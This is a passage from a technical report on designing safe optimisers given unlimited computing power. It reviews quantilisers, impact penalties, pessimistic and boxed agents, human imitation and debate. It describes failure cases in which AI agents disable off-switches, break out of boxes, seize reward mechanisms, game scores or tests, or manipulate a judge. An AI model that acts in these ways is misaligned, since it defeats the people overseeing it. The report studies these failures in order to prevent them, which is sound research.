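where C and β are constants that depend on how much the measurements overlap, and β is less than 1. The classifier can therefore reduce its risk towards zero only by rejecting nearly all the safe changes too. Suppose that δ is 1/n² at the nth change and β is 3/4. Then t is at most C/n^1.5, and even over infinitely many changes these chances add up to no more than about 2.6C. Scrivens proves that the total is finite whenever δ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided that the overlap meets a technical condition. If the risk falls more slowly than that, a classifier may be able to go on accepting improvements forever, though very rarely.

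The limit is severe even for a finite number of changes. Suppose a classifier gives each change a score, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones on average. Suppose also that it must judge a million changes, and that its chances of accepting an unsafe one may add up to no more than 1. It must then set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high. A verifier that could prove half of all safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in a million.

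These figures depend on how good the classifier is. If safe changes scored five standard deviations higher on average, the classifier could accept about 60% of them within the same risk limit, more than that verifier accepts.

Scrivens's verifier uses a geometric argument. Suppose a system's behaviour is a distance m from anything unsafe, and changing its parameters by one unit moves its behaviour by at most L. Any parameter change smaller than m/L is then safe. Every system with a safety margin therefore has a ball of safe systems around it, which contradicts Yao's claim about measure zero.

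In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. But the guarantee relied on an estimate of L. Scrivens could prove a value for L only when far fewer parameters were allowed to change. The laptop could check each change exhaustively instead of relying on the estimate.

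## How can an optimiser be limited when its computing power is not?

Proving that a program is safe requires an exact definition of harm, and for most real tasks nobody can write one. Theorists have therefore looked for rules that keep an optimiser fairly safe without a list of everything it should avoid. Weaker hardware would also limit an optimiser, but Yitz's laptop has unlimited computing power, so the limit has to lie in how the program chooses.

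### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, and which would not care whether it caused a crash. A quantiliser works differently:

1. Its designer chooses a trusted distribution D, which gives every action a probability. D might describe what skilled people do in the same job.
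2. The agent ranks the actions by their scores.
3. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of D, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to D.

If q is 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser that considers only the actions D allows.

The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D. To bring that total up to 1, the agent makes each of them 1/q times as likely as before, and drops the rest. So if P(a) is the chance that the agent picks action a, then P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

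Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If ordinary actions cause an accident once in a million times and q is 0.01, the agent causes one at most once in 10,000 times. It would reach that rate only if every accident-causing action scored in the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

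The bound does not depend on computing power. With more computing power, the agent can rank actions more accurately, but it still can't make a rare action more than 1/q times as likely.

The earlier water filter example shows what we give up by doing this. Suppose D describes the designs human engineers would propose, value and error follow the same bell curves as before, and one design in a million poisons somebody.

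| Fraction q | Highest possible chance of a poisoning | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.000001 | No limit | 8.9 |

A smaller q gives better filters and a weaker guarantee. In the last row the bound is 1, which is no guarantee at all.

No rule can do better than a quantiliser if the designer knows only that D does little harm on average. If a rule picked some action more than 1/q times as often as D does, all the harm might come from that action, and the rule would then exceed the limit. The most a rule can do is pick the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as often as D does, which is how a quantiliser works. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe way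 of acting.

One critic thinks the guarantee is little better than what you would get by limiting an optimiser to a short output. If a few bits are enough to name a program that generates an action, a quantiliser does about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is fewer than seven for q = 0.01. The comparison seems right, and it explains why quantilisers have the same weakness as the restricted oracles. They are safe while they choose among a few possibilities, but a task that ordinary people would complete by luck once in 10^30 attempts needs a q of about 10^-30. The guarantee is then useful only if ordinary actions cause disasters much more rarely than that.

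The designer also needs a trustworthy distribution, which rules out a random choice among all programs. Records of human behaviour are better, though people may do a lot of harm that doesn't show in the records. Routine decisions can have large effects years later, some terrible and some wonderful, which roughly cancel out on average. But a quantiliser might drop the actions with the good effects and keep those with the bad ones.

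Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this matters by splitting what the designer wants into the stated score and an unstated remainder. If the remainder can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, a quantiliser has the best guarantee. If it can also be arbitrarily good, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because the actions a quantiliser drops may have offset the harm from those it keeps. If the remainder can't be worse than some fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation.

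Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In video pinball, for example, the designer wanted a high score, but not one earned by trapping the ball between two bumpers and leaving it to bounce. Systems trained to maximise the stated score exploited that score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than those systems. Imitating human players worked slightly better still in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory gave quantilisers a guarantee. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only when the task was to make a one-legged robot hop.

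Developers may not want to give up even this much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that making agents optimise less strongly would carry "a significant performance cost", because it weakens their planning everywhere, and doubts that the change would be worthwhile.

### When small choices add up

The bound covers a single choice. An agent that makes n choices, each from its own top fraction q, can make a particular sequence up to (1/q)^n times as likely as it is under D. With q = 0.01, three choices allow a factor of a million, so the bound no longer guarantees that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under D will stay unlikely.

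Suppose a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and D is a coin toss. Another computer records a 1 for each sale and a 0 for each purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. If q is 0.5, no single trade is more than twice as likely as under D. But the trades together could encode a dangerous program that coin tosses would almost never produce.

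The agent could instead choose its whole plan at once. For example, suppose that in each round of a two-round game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. D makes all numbers equally likely, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilises each round separately, its average total score is 1.875, but it can make a harmful pair of numbers 64 times as likely as under D. If it picks from the top eighth of all pairs, it can make a harmful pair at most 8 times as likely, but its average total score falls to 1.67. The loss in score would be much greater for a plan with thousands of steps.

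If the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate choices, the agent can quantilise each choice and the 1/q limit still holds for the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends this idea to agents whose actions change the situation they face next, and gives an efficient algorithm. The trading program breaks the assumption because its trades do harm only in combination. Harmful combinations seem unlikely to arise by accident, but an agent with unlimited computing power could find them if they raised the score.

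### Penalties for changing the world

A quantiliser gives up the best action for the sake of safety. Another approach keeps the search for the best action but makes large side effects count against it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an agent that maximises

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, such as making paperclips; R measures the agent's impact on the world; and μ sets how much that impact matters. The designer caps u so that no number of paperclips could justify an enormous impact.

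Armstrong and Levinstein define R by comparing two worlds, one where somebody switches the AI on and one where the switch fails. They suggest sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the second world is a real possibility. The designer then describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would presumably disturb many of them.

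Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest version of R takes every possible combination of values, finds how much the AI changes its probability, and returns the largest change. This version is too weak. Suppose that without the AI there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and with it there are 1,000 completely different ones, also equally likely. No probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is tiny, even though none of the original futures can still happen. Adding up all the changes would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the measure.

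Because R compares probabilities, it does not count effects that nobody could foresee. If the AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a very close election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it because any breakfast might have done the same.

The main drawback is that the AI may do nothing useful. Its designers could start with a very high μ, at which it does nothing, and lower it until the AI starts to work. But they don't know how wide the range is in which the AI is both useful and safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no such range, since the news that an AI had done anything could itself change the world.

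Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to permit particular large effects. Suppose people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim it, because saving the Earth would have a huge impact. So they ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical, and design each to care only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right number has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

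This approach has no theorem like the one for quantilisers. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI might find a loophole, change the part of itself that calculates R, or be one of many low-impact AIs whose effects add up. *Low impact agency* (2023), a later review, finds that even defining low impact is still difficult.

### Could the penalty itself cause drastic action?

Some critics think a large penalty for impact would make an AI more dangerous. Suppose an oracle answers a question, and the person who reads the answer sneezes. The sneeze changes the air currents and prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To return the world to the course it would have taken without the answer, the oracle breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

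A defender replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never choose an action with an expected penalty above 1. The designer only has to make sure that any drastic action has a penalty larger than that.

The sneeze also has almost no effect on the penalty, because the AI can't predict what the sneeze will do. Suppose a hurricane happens if an odd number of 1,000 other small events happen, and the AI is 99% sure about each one, independently. A sneeze would change an odd number to even, or an even number to odd. But the AI's probability of a hurricane is within a billionth of 50% in either case, so it has no reason to do anything. More computation would not change this, because the AI lacks information about the events.

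The critics answered that some consequences are easy to predict. Suppose somebody asks the oracle whether a certain program halts. The oracle predicts that the answer will prove a theorem, that the theorem will lead to a new source of energy, and that a refusal to answer would reveal how important the question was. Every option then has a large, foreseeable effect, and doing nothing no longer avoids the penalty. The option with the smallest penalty might be to undo the effect by force.

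The defender proposed counting only what happens outside a sealed box during the next hour. Before the hour ended, people would destroy everything in the box except the answer. They would read the answer after the hour was over, so its effects would come too late to count. The critics objected that the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer would provide most of the safety. The defender accepted that the scheme had narrow uses and doubted that anyone would find a more general measure of impact.

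Both sides seem to be right about different cases. A penalty gives the AI no reason to act drastically as long as some harmless option incurs no penalty. The danger arises when the penalty is based on how far the world differs from one in which the AI never existed, because once the AI's presence has changed things, it may have no such option left.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, also does without a list of variables. It gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

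adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s. Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to score on extra goal i after that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has two extra goals. If it does nothing, it could later score 30 on one and 10 on the other. If it takes a shortcut through a stack of vases, it could still score 30 on the first but only 4 on the second. The total change is 6 out of 40, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 6/40, or about 0.1. The robot goes the long way round unless the shortcut is worth more than that.

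The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to reach its destination without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, and five random goals were enough to prevent the damage. They argue that this works because breaking things interferes with many goals at once, including the one the designers intended.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue its extra goals. An agent that hides from people who want to switch it off becomes better able to pursue all of them, so it should be penalised.

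Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step also removes an incentive for a robot to undo its own good work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. If the robot compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it might take the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise comparison gives it no reason to do that, but it also gives it no reason to repair damage it did earlier.

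Turner and colleagues prove that their agent's estimates converge as it learns, but not that the harm stays below any limit. They also report a serious failure in a test where the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the off-switch within two steps. Disabling it at the first step should have brought a large penalty. But if the agent did nothing for that step, it could still disable the switch at the next one, so the two options looked almost the same. With an extra goal that gives one point for each step the agent stays on, the penalty was 1 instead of 250. They suggest simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps.

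Too strong a penalty stops the agent from finishing its task. In the experiments, reaching the destination earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, which reduced the agent's score on every extra goal to zero. The adjusted reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ automatically after each good or bad outcome, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at a level people choose. This helps with frequent, minor harms, but not with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

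### An agent that assumes the worst

AIXI judges a plan by its average reward over all the ways the world might be. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces that average with the worst plausible case. Its agent weighs theories of the world much as AIXI does, takes the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the plan whose lowest reward under any of those theories is highest.

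Suppose the agent has three theories, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that β is 0.85. It considers the first two. A bold plan would earn 0.9 if the first is true and 0.2 if the second is. A cautious plan would earn 0.5 in both cases. The bold plan is better on average, but the agent picks the cautious one.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, such as a person, choose its next action. It is more likely to defer when it thinks the mentor might get much more reward than its own worst-case estimate, and it always defers when that estimate is zero.

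The main theorem covers any event E that has never happened, such as the destruction of a city. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true theory of the world. A false theory could match the true one until E happens and then predict zero reward forever, and c is that false theory's weight divided by the true theory's. Until E happens, both theories fit the data equally well, so no evidence can rule out the false one. If β is high enough, the agent always counts the false theory as plausible, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

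As with a quantiliser, nobody needs to describe E in advance. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor on average, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can do more than copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent will choose that one more than half the time.

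These results depend on the strong assumptions that the true theory is among those the agent considers and that a program can detect E within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem also gives no protection if the mentor causes the disaster. As with AIXI, the laptop could run only a capped version, and the guarantee would then hold only if the true theory fell within the caps.

The required caution can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β has to be at least 0.99999999999 to keep the chance of E below 1%. The agent then takes into account a huge number of unlikely theories, some of which predict disaster from good plans. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. The first cure for a disease is unprecedented too, so a sufficiently cautious agent would probably leave it to the mentor.

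### An agent that cares only about the current session

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, remove a long-term planner's reason to seize power by giving the agent a short horizon and a sealed room:

1. A human operator sits with the computer in a room that no information can leave. The agent prints text, and the operator types replies and rewards.
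2. The agent tries to maximise only its reward for the current session.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero.

The agent could perhaps persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then the session would be over and its rewards fixed, so taking over the world would earn it no more reward.

The agent still has to learn this. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the session. As with the magic box and the camera, it can't work out from its past rewards whether this is true.

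Cohen and colleagues deal with it by penalising theories that use a lot of memory to predict what happens during a session. A theory in which rewards depend on later events outside the room has to model the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. They prove that if such theories do need more memory, an agent with a strong enough penalty will almost certainly end up using only harmless theories. As evidence, they found that among AI systems that had done well on a public set of tests, those for larger environments used more memory. This is fairly weak support, because the assumption covers every possible theory.

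They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some sessions, provided that its theories include the truth about both the world and the mentor. Like the pessimistic agent's results, this holds only in the long run. The theorem doesn't establish how many sessions will pass before the agent is safe, and the agent could do harm in the meantime.

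The agent is useful only for tasks that an operator can set and judge in one session. It has a reason to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this problem by trial and error, since the agent gains nothing from what happens after the session. But a wrong answer about a bridge or a medicine could kill people who act on it.

Developers can use a weaker form of this idea in real systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes work by Farquhar and colleagues in 2025 on language models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that writes the tests for a program and then the program itself can learn to write easy tests so that its program will pass. Farquhar and colleagues prevented this by training each step without regard to later results and rewarding it for an overseer's approval at the time.

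### Staying close to a trusted imitator

When developers train language models on people's ratings, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This resembles a quantiliser, but the penalty uses a different measure of distance. It is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's choices, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each choice is under the new model than under the original.

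A quantiliser limits how much likelier any single action can become, whereas a limit on KL divergence restricts only the average change, which leaves room for rare and extreme choices. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original system and being no more useful than it.

KL divergence is the wrong measure for preventing rare disasters, as the filters with heavy-tailed errors show. Only about one design in 10^24 has an error above 10^12 points. Suppose a system picks one of those designs once in a million times and otherwise does exactly what the original would. Its average score is about a million, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00004. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a far larger divergence, about 4.6, but it would pick one of those designs at most once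 in 10^22 times.

The trick doesn't work with light-tailed errors, because extreme scores are so rare that the penalty for reaching them grows faster than the benefit. But Carey points to a related problem with any method that adds an imitation score to a task score and takes the single best action. If there is a continuous range of actions, the trusted person has zero probability of taking exactly that one, so good demonstrations don't limit how harmful it could be.

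The trusted system may also be a predictor of what a trusted person would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a 2024 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, studies this case. An ideal predictor, like Solomonoff induction, has to consider many theories of how the person behaves. One theory is that the person will act normally until some event that has never happened before, then do whatever earns the most reward. Until that event, the theory fits the evidence perfectly. If it takes 100 more bits to write down than the true theory, the predictor gives it 2^(−100) times as much weight.

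Even a probability that small limits the penalty. A system that behaves as the false theory predicts has a total KL divergence of at most about 100 × ln 2, or 69, however long it runs. A powerful agent could bring about the new event, incur that fixed penalty and collect reward from then on. More computation makes this easier because it helps the agent find the event and work out the best plan. Cohen and his co-authors also trained a language model in this way and found signs that the problem could matter in practice, though they thought current systems were too weak to show it in full.

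They suggest changing the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator would give each action only the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the person gives it, and would ask for help when the theories disagreed. The false theory could then no longer make a harmful action acceptable, because the true theory would give that action a low probability. But much like the pessimistic agent, the imitator would have to stop and ask a person in unfamiliar situations, where people might most want a powerful optimiser's help.

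## Could unlimited computation be used to build something both safe and useful?

In the report so far, unlimited computation has mostly made imperfect goals more dangerous. It should also help an honest designer, who can ignore running time and write the simplest program that does the right thing. Does that make a safe design easier to write down?

Unlimited computation makes it easier to design a powerful agent. The definition of AIXI fits on one line because brute force replaces nearly everything that makes practical AI complicated. There is no agreed definition of a beneficial agent, at any length. A commenter on *Just imitate humans*, a forum post about copying people's behaviour, explains the difference by how much data each definition needs. Watching people try to solve a few puzzles is enough to get a rough idea of how intelligent they are, but describing everything they value would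 take far more data. A search with little data will therefore tend to find an optimiser with the wrong goals.

To avoid writing the values down, some theorists assume that someone else will supply them, and others have the program refer to people, who already have them.

### A vote among all possible goals

In 2019 Hobson posed the puzzle of what someone should save from a hypercomputer if they will receive a correct statement of human values only after it disappears. They can run any code on the hypercomputer and keep one terabyte of the results. Afterwards, they have an ordinary computer fast enough to run an efficient superintelligence.

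The search can't use the values, so it has to find a program that will faithfully serve whatever goal it receives later. Hobson's answer assumes that people with a hypercomputer could already write a safe agent, F, that pursues any goal u:

1. List every possible terabyte of data, and treat each one as a program A that takes a goal as its input. There are about 10^(2.4 trillion) of them.
2. For each program and each goal u, ask the agent F(u) whether A would be aligned with it if A received the goal u.
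3. Keep the program that the largest share of these agents approve, and check that the share is very close to 100%.
4. When the statement of human values arrives, give it to the winning program.

Yitz's laptop could hold this vote too, if the programmer limited the length of the goals and F always halted.

The construction turns a safe agent that needs a hypercomputer into one that doesn't, which suggests that unlimited computation can solve the problem of efficiency. But it takes the original safe agent, F, as given, and writing F is the hard part. Nobody knew how to write an agent that maximises the amount of diamond, even with vast computing power. An agent that learns from rewards may seize the camera that determines its rewards instead of making diamonds.

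Hobson adds that F must not vote strategically. Each agent F(u) pursues its own goal and could use its vote to influence the world. If the agents could predict one another, they might all approve a program that ignores its input and pursues a compromise between their goals.

Even if every vote is honest, a program could win and still fail for human values. There are about 2 × 10^301 goals of up to 1,000 bits, and most are gibberish. A program that fails for only one in a billion of them still fails for about 2 × 10^292. The programmer could require a unanimous vote, but then a single goal that no program can serve would rule out every candidate.

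Like the laptop, the winning program would also work just as well for a thief, who could give it a different goal.

### Defining a goal by what someone would conclude

Hobson's puzzle leaves open where the statement of values comes from. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal without one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" means specifying a process that would work out what is good, instead of specifying what is good. The forum discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* goes through Christiano's version, which works roughly like this:

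1. Record detailed data about a person's brain.
2. Define a simulated person as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
3. Imagine putting this person in a simulated world with unlimited computing power. They can make it pleasant, create colleagues and think for as long as they like.
4. At the end, the simulated world outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

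The AI can influence the number because the simulated people may work out what it would do and base their score on that. For example, they could give a high score only if the AI replaced itself with a better-designed agent.

The AI could estimate the score without running any of this. The number of primes below 10^1,000 is also easy to define and would take far too long to count, yet anyone can tell that it is more than a million. Similarly, an AI could guess that the simulated people would give a low score to a world full of torture. Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar.

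One reader tested the claim about torture by changing the definition slightly. Suppose the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which a brute-force search could recover the original. The goal is mathematically the same, but an AI on an ordinary computer could no longer work out from the definition that torture is bad. Christiano hoped the AI could learn about the definition by watching people or asking them. The objection matters only for ordinary computers, because an AI on the laptop with unlimited computing power could recover the data by brute force.

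An AI might also do great damage before it understood its goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the AI might seize them first and learn what people value later. Another reader replied that an AI clever enough to see the benefit of taking over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems too optimistic, because an AI could plan a takeover without knowing anything about ethics.

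Other objections are that the person in the simulation might spend eternity with an attractive simulated companion instead of working, or that their values might drift over thousands of years. Christiano accepted that values could change in odd ways. For example, someone who found they had infinitely powerful computers would realise their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about whether hypothetical people matter.

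The designer also has to make ethical choices before the simulation starts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that a good model of a person might include hunger but never let that person make decisions while hungry. Some people think best on a walk, and others lying face down on a couch. After hundreds of simulated years, small choices like these could lead to very different conclusions.

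Christiano later proposed a definition based on people living in the real world under the AI's protection. Each person would judge only their own near future and could pass harder questions to people living slightly later. These people should be easier for an AI to predict than hypothetical people with infinite computers. But if the later people realised the AI had made a mistake long ago, they might not admit it, because correcting the mistake could mean they never existed.

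The laptop's owner could run the simulation directly and ask for a finished design instead of a number. One such plan would place simulated researchers, with laboratories and farms, on a simulated Earth as it was two billion years ago, and give their descendants as long as they needed to solve the problem. If a century passed without enough radio signals leaving the planet, the simulation would stop and report an error. The plan requires complete knowledge of physics and of the present state of the world, which the laptop does not provide. Running it would also create a civilisation of simulated minds, who might suffer.

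### Copying people and running them fast

A simpler plan is to copy how people behave and use the copies as workers. *Just imitate humans* suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them pictures, videos and sounds, and recording what they type. With unlimited computation, a program could find the most probable model of the group's behaviour. The designer would then freeze the model and run many fast copies. The question is whether enough copies could prevent anybody from building a dangerous AI.

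Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a good imitator of humans would not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took total control and accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human. The danger described earlier came from an optimiser penalised for departing from an imitator, whereas this argument is about an imitator on its own.

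Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is that accurate prediction may require a part of the system that decides what to think about, and that this part might try to take over the world to get more computing power. They reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected its own calculation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else, so it has no reason to look for ways to influence the outside world.

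This is a good argument about a part that learns from experience, but it is less reassuring about brute-force search, which might also find a program containing an agent that already believes it can affect the outside world. The argument also covers only imitation, and developers usually optimise language models for other things after training them to imitate human text.

Commenters on *Just imitate humans* worried more about getting a good imitation. During training, the system might become a rough copy of a person with slightly wrong values. More training could correct the values, or it could make the system better at working out what a person would do and pretending to be one. The commenter who raised this thought the second outcome was more likely and would produce a clever agent with alien goals.

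The laptop can't supply more data. Someone who types 40 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year produces 4.8 million words. At Shannon's rate of about 1.5 bits per letter, that is roughly 4.5 megabytes of information, or 45 megabytes for a house of ten people. Nobody knows whether that is enough to capture how they would behave in a crisis. The shortest program that fits the records might be a simulation of the universe with a pointer to the hard drive where the records are stored, rather than a model of the people. It would then predict whatever came next on the drive.

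Accurate copies could still be dangerous, because people often behave worse when they gain power. One supporter of the idea thought a small group could keep a huge population of copies under control, because the group would have total surveillance, control all information, and be able to reward the copies using almost no resources. The supporter called this "a dictator's dream" and guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year.

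A critic doubted that anyone had found a robust way to maintain such a system, and thought running one might corrupt the real people in charge. Using the copies to stop everybody else from building AI could also start a war. Most jobs don't require a detailed model of a human, so a competitor that skipped the precaution could build a useful AI with less computing power, then use its profits to grow. The supporter conceded this point.

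Unlimited computation would remove that disadvantage, because the laptop's owner could run a detailed model as easily as a crude one. It would not fix the shortage of data or lessen the temptations of power.

### Debate before a limited judge

We roughly understand the motives of copied people, whereas debate is meant to get true answers from systems whose motives we don't know. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs answer a question and then take turns criticising each other's claims. A human judge picks the winner. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

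The complexity result behind debate replaces the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. H can solve the problems in P by itself. If one AI offers evidence for H to check, H can solve those in NP. If two opposed AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns, H can solve every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

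The proof uses a known fact about PSPACE. For any problem in the class, there is a judge H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until H decides in her favour. That is a winning strategy for Alice, so if both debaters play perfectly, she wins exactly when the answer is "yes".

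For example, suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks her how many are below 512. Her counts for the two halves must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They keep halving the range, and after ten rounds Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of 2^400 numbers, too many to check one by one even using the whole universe as a computer, takes only 400 rounds.

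Debate could also settle questions that the theorem oracle probably couldn't. There may be no short proof that a position in Go is winning, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and a novice can count the score.

The laptop's owner doesn't need a debate for questions like these, because the laptop can answer them directly. Debate would be more useful for questions that depend on human judgement, but the theorem applies much less well to those, because it lets the designer choose a judge H that never makes a mistake. A real judge might hold on to a false belief whatever Bob said, or fail to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues think there is some level of judging ability above which debate works, but experiments are needed to find out whether people reach it.

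A debater with unlimited computing power would also find any sentence that could manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence could do this, so they would keep statements short and let the opponent expose any attempt. Their doubt is only a guess about people, and an unlimited search would find any short sentence that proved it wrong.

Debate is also harder when it is about a simulation with random noise, such as a weather forecast. Alice could choose noise that makes every step plausible but leads to an extremely unlikely result, and Bob might have no single false step to point to.

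In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a neural network as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the judge needs to read very little. Suppose a calculation is made up of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a billion gates, the judge reads 30 bits to learn which gate Bob chose, then 3 more to check its output and two inputs. In general, for any problem that efficient debate can solve, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. This result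 still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Can these ideas work on ordinary computers?

Taylor thinks that solutions for unlimited machines could lead to practical ones. In a 2015 comment on *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, by Gooen and Shovelain, Taylor suggested that researchers first design a safe AI that uses a hypercomputer, then replace each use of the hypercomputer with an ability that ordinary AI might develop, such as making good predictions. If this worked, people could build a safe AI by making sufficiently capable AI and putting it in the right design. Taylor thought it possible that 20 highly competent people could find such a design in 20 years.

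A critic replied that reasoning about hypercomputers would mostly produce paradoxes, and preferred to start from finite machines. Taylor agreed that each ideal method should be one that a finite computer can approximate more closely as its power grows. Solomonoff induction and the search for a proof both meet this condition.

Debate is a good test of Taylor's view, because researchers have spent years adapting it to limited machines. With unlimited computing power, Bob can always find the flaw in a false argument, but on a real machine he may not. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a 600-digit number into a million ranges and claims that the number is prime because none of them contains an actual factor. Bob can quickly discover that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her million claims is false. But he may not be able to tell which, because finding a factor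 may be hopelessly slow. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose in earlier experiments on debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. Under these rules, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average without much more computing power than she has.

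This safety has a cost in usefulness. Even if Alice's number really is prime, her argument would fail if just one of the million claims were false. Bob can doubt each claim very slightly, and together those doubts sink the argument. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The method rejects correct arguments that are too delicate, because it can't tell them from false ones. (A revised version in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability, after the authors found an error in the main theorem.)

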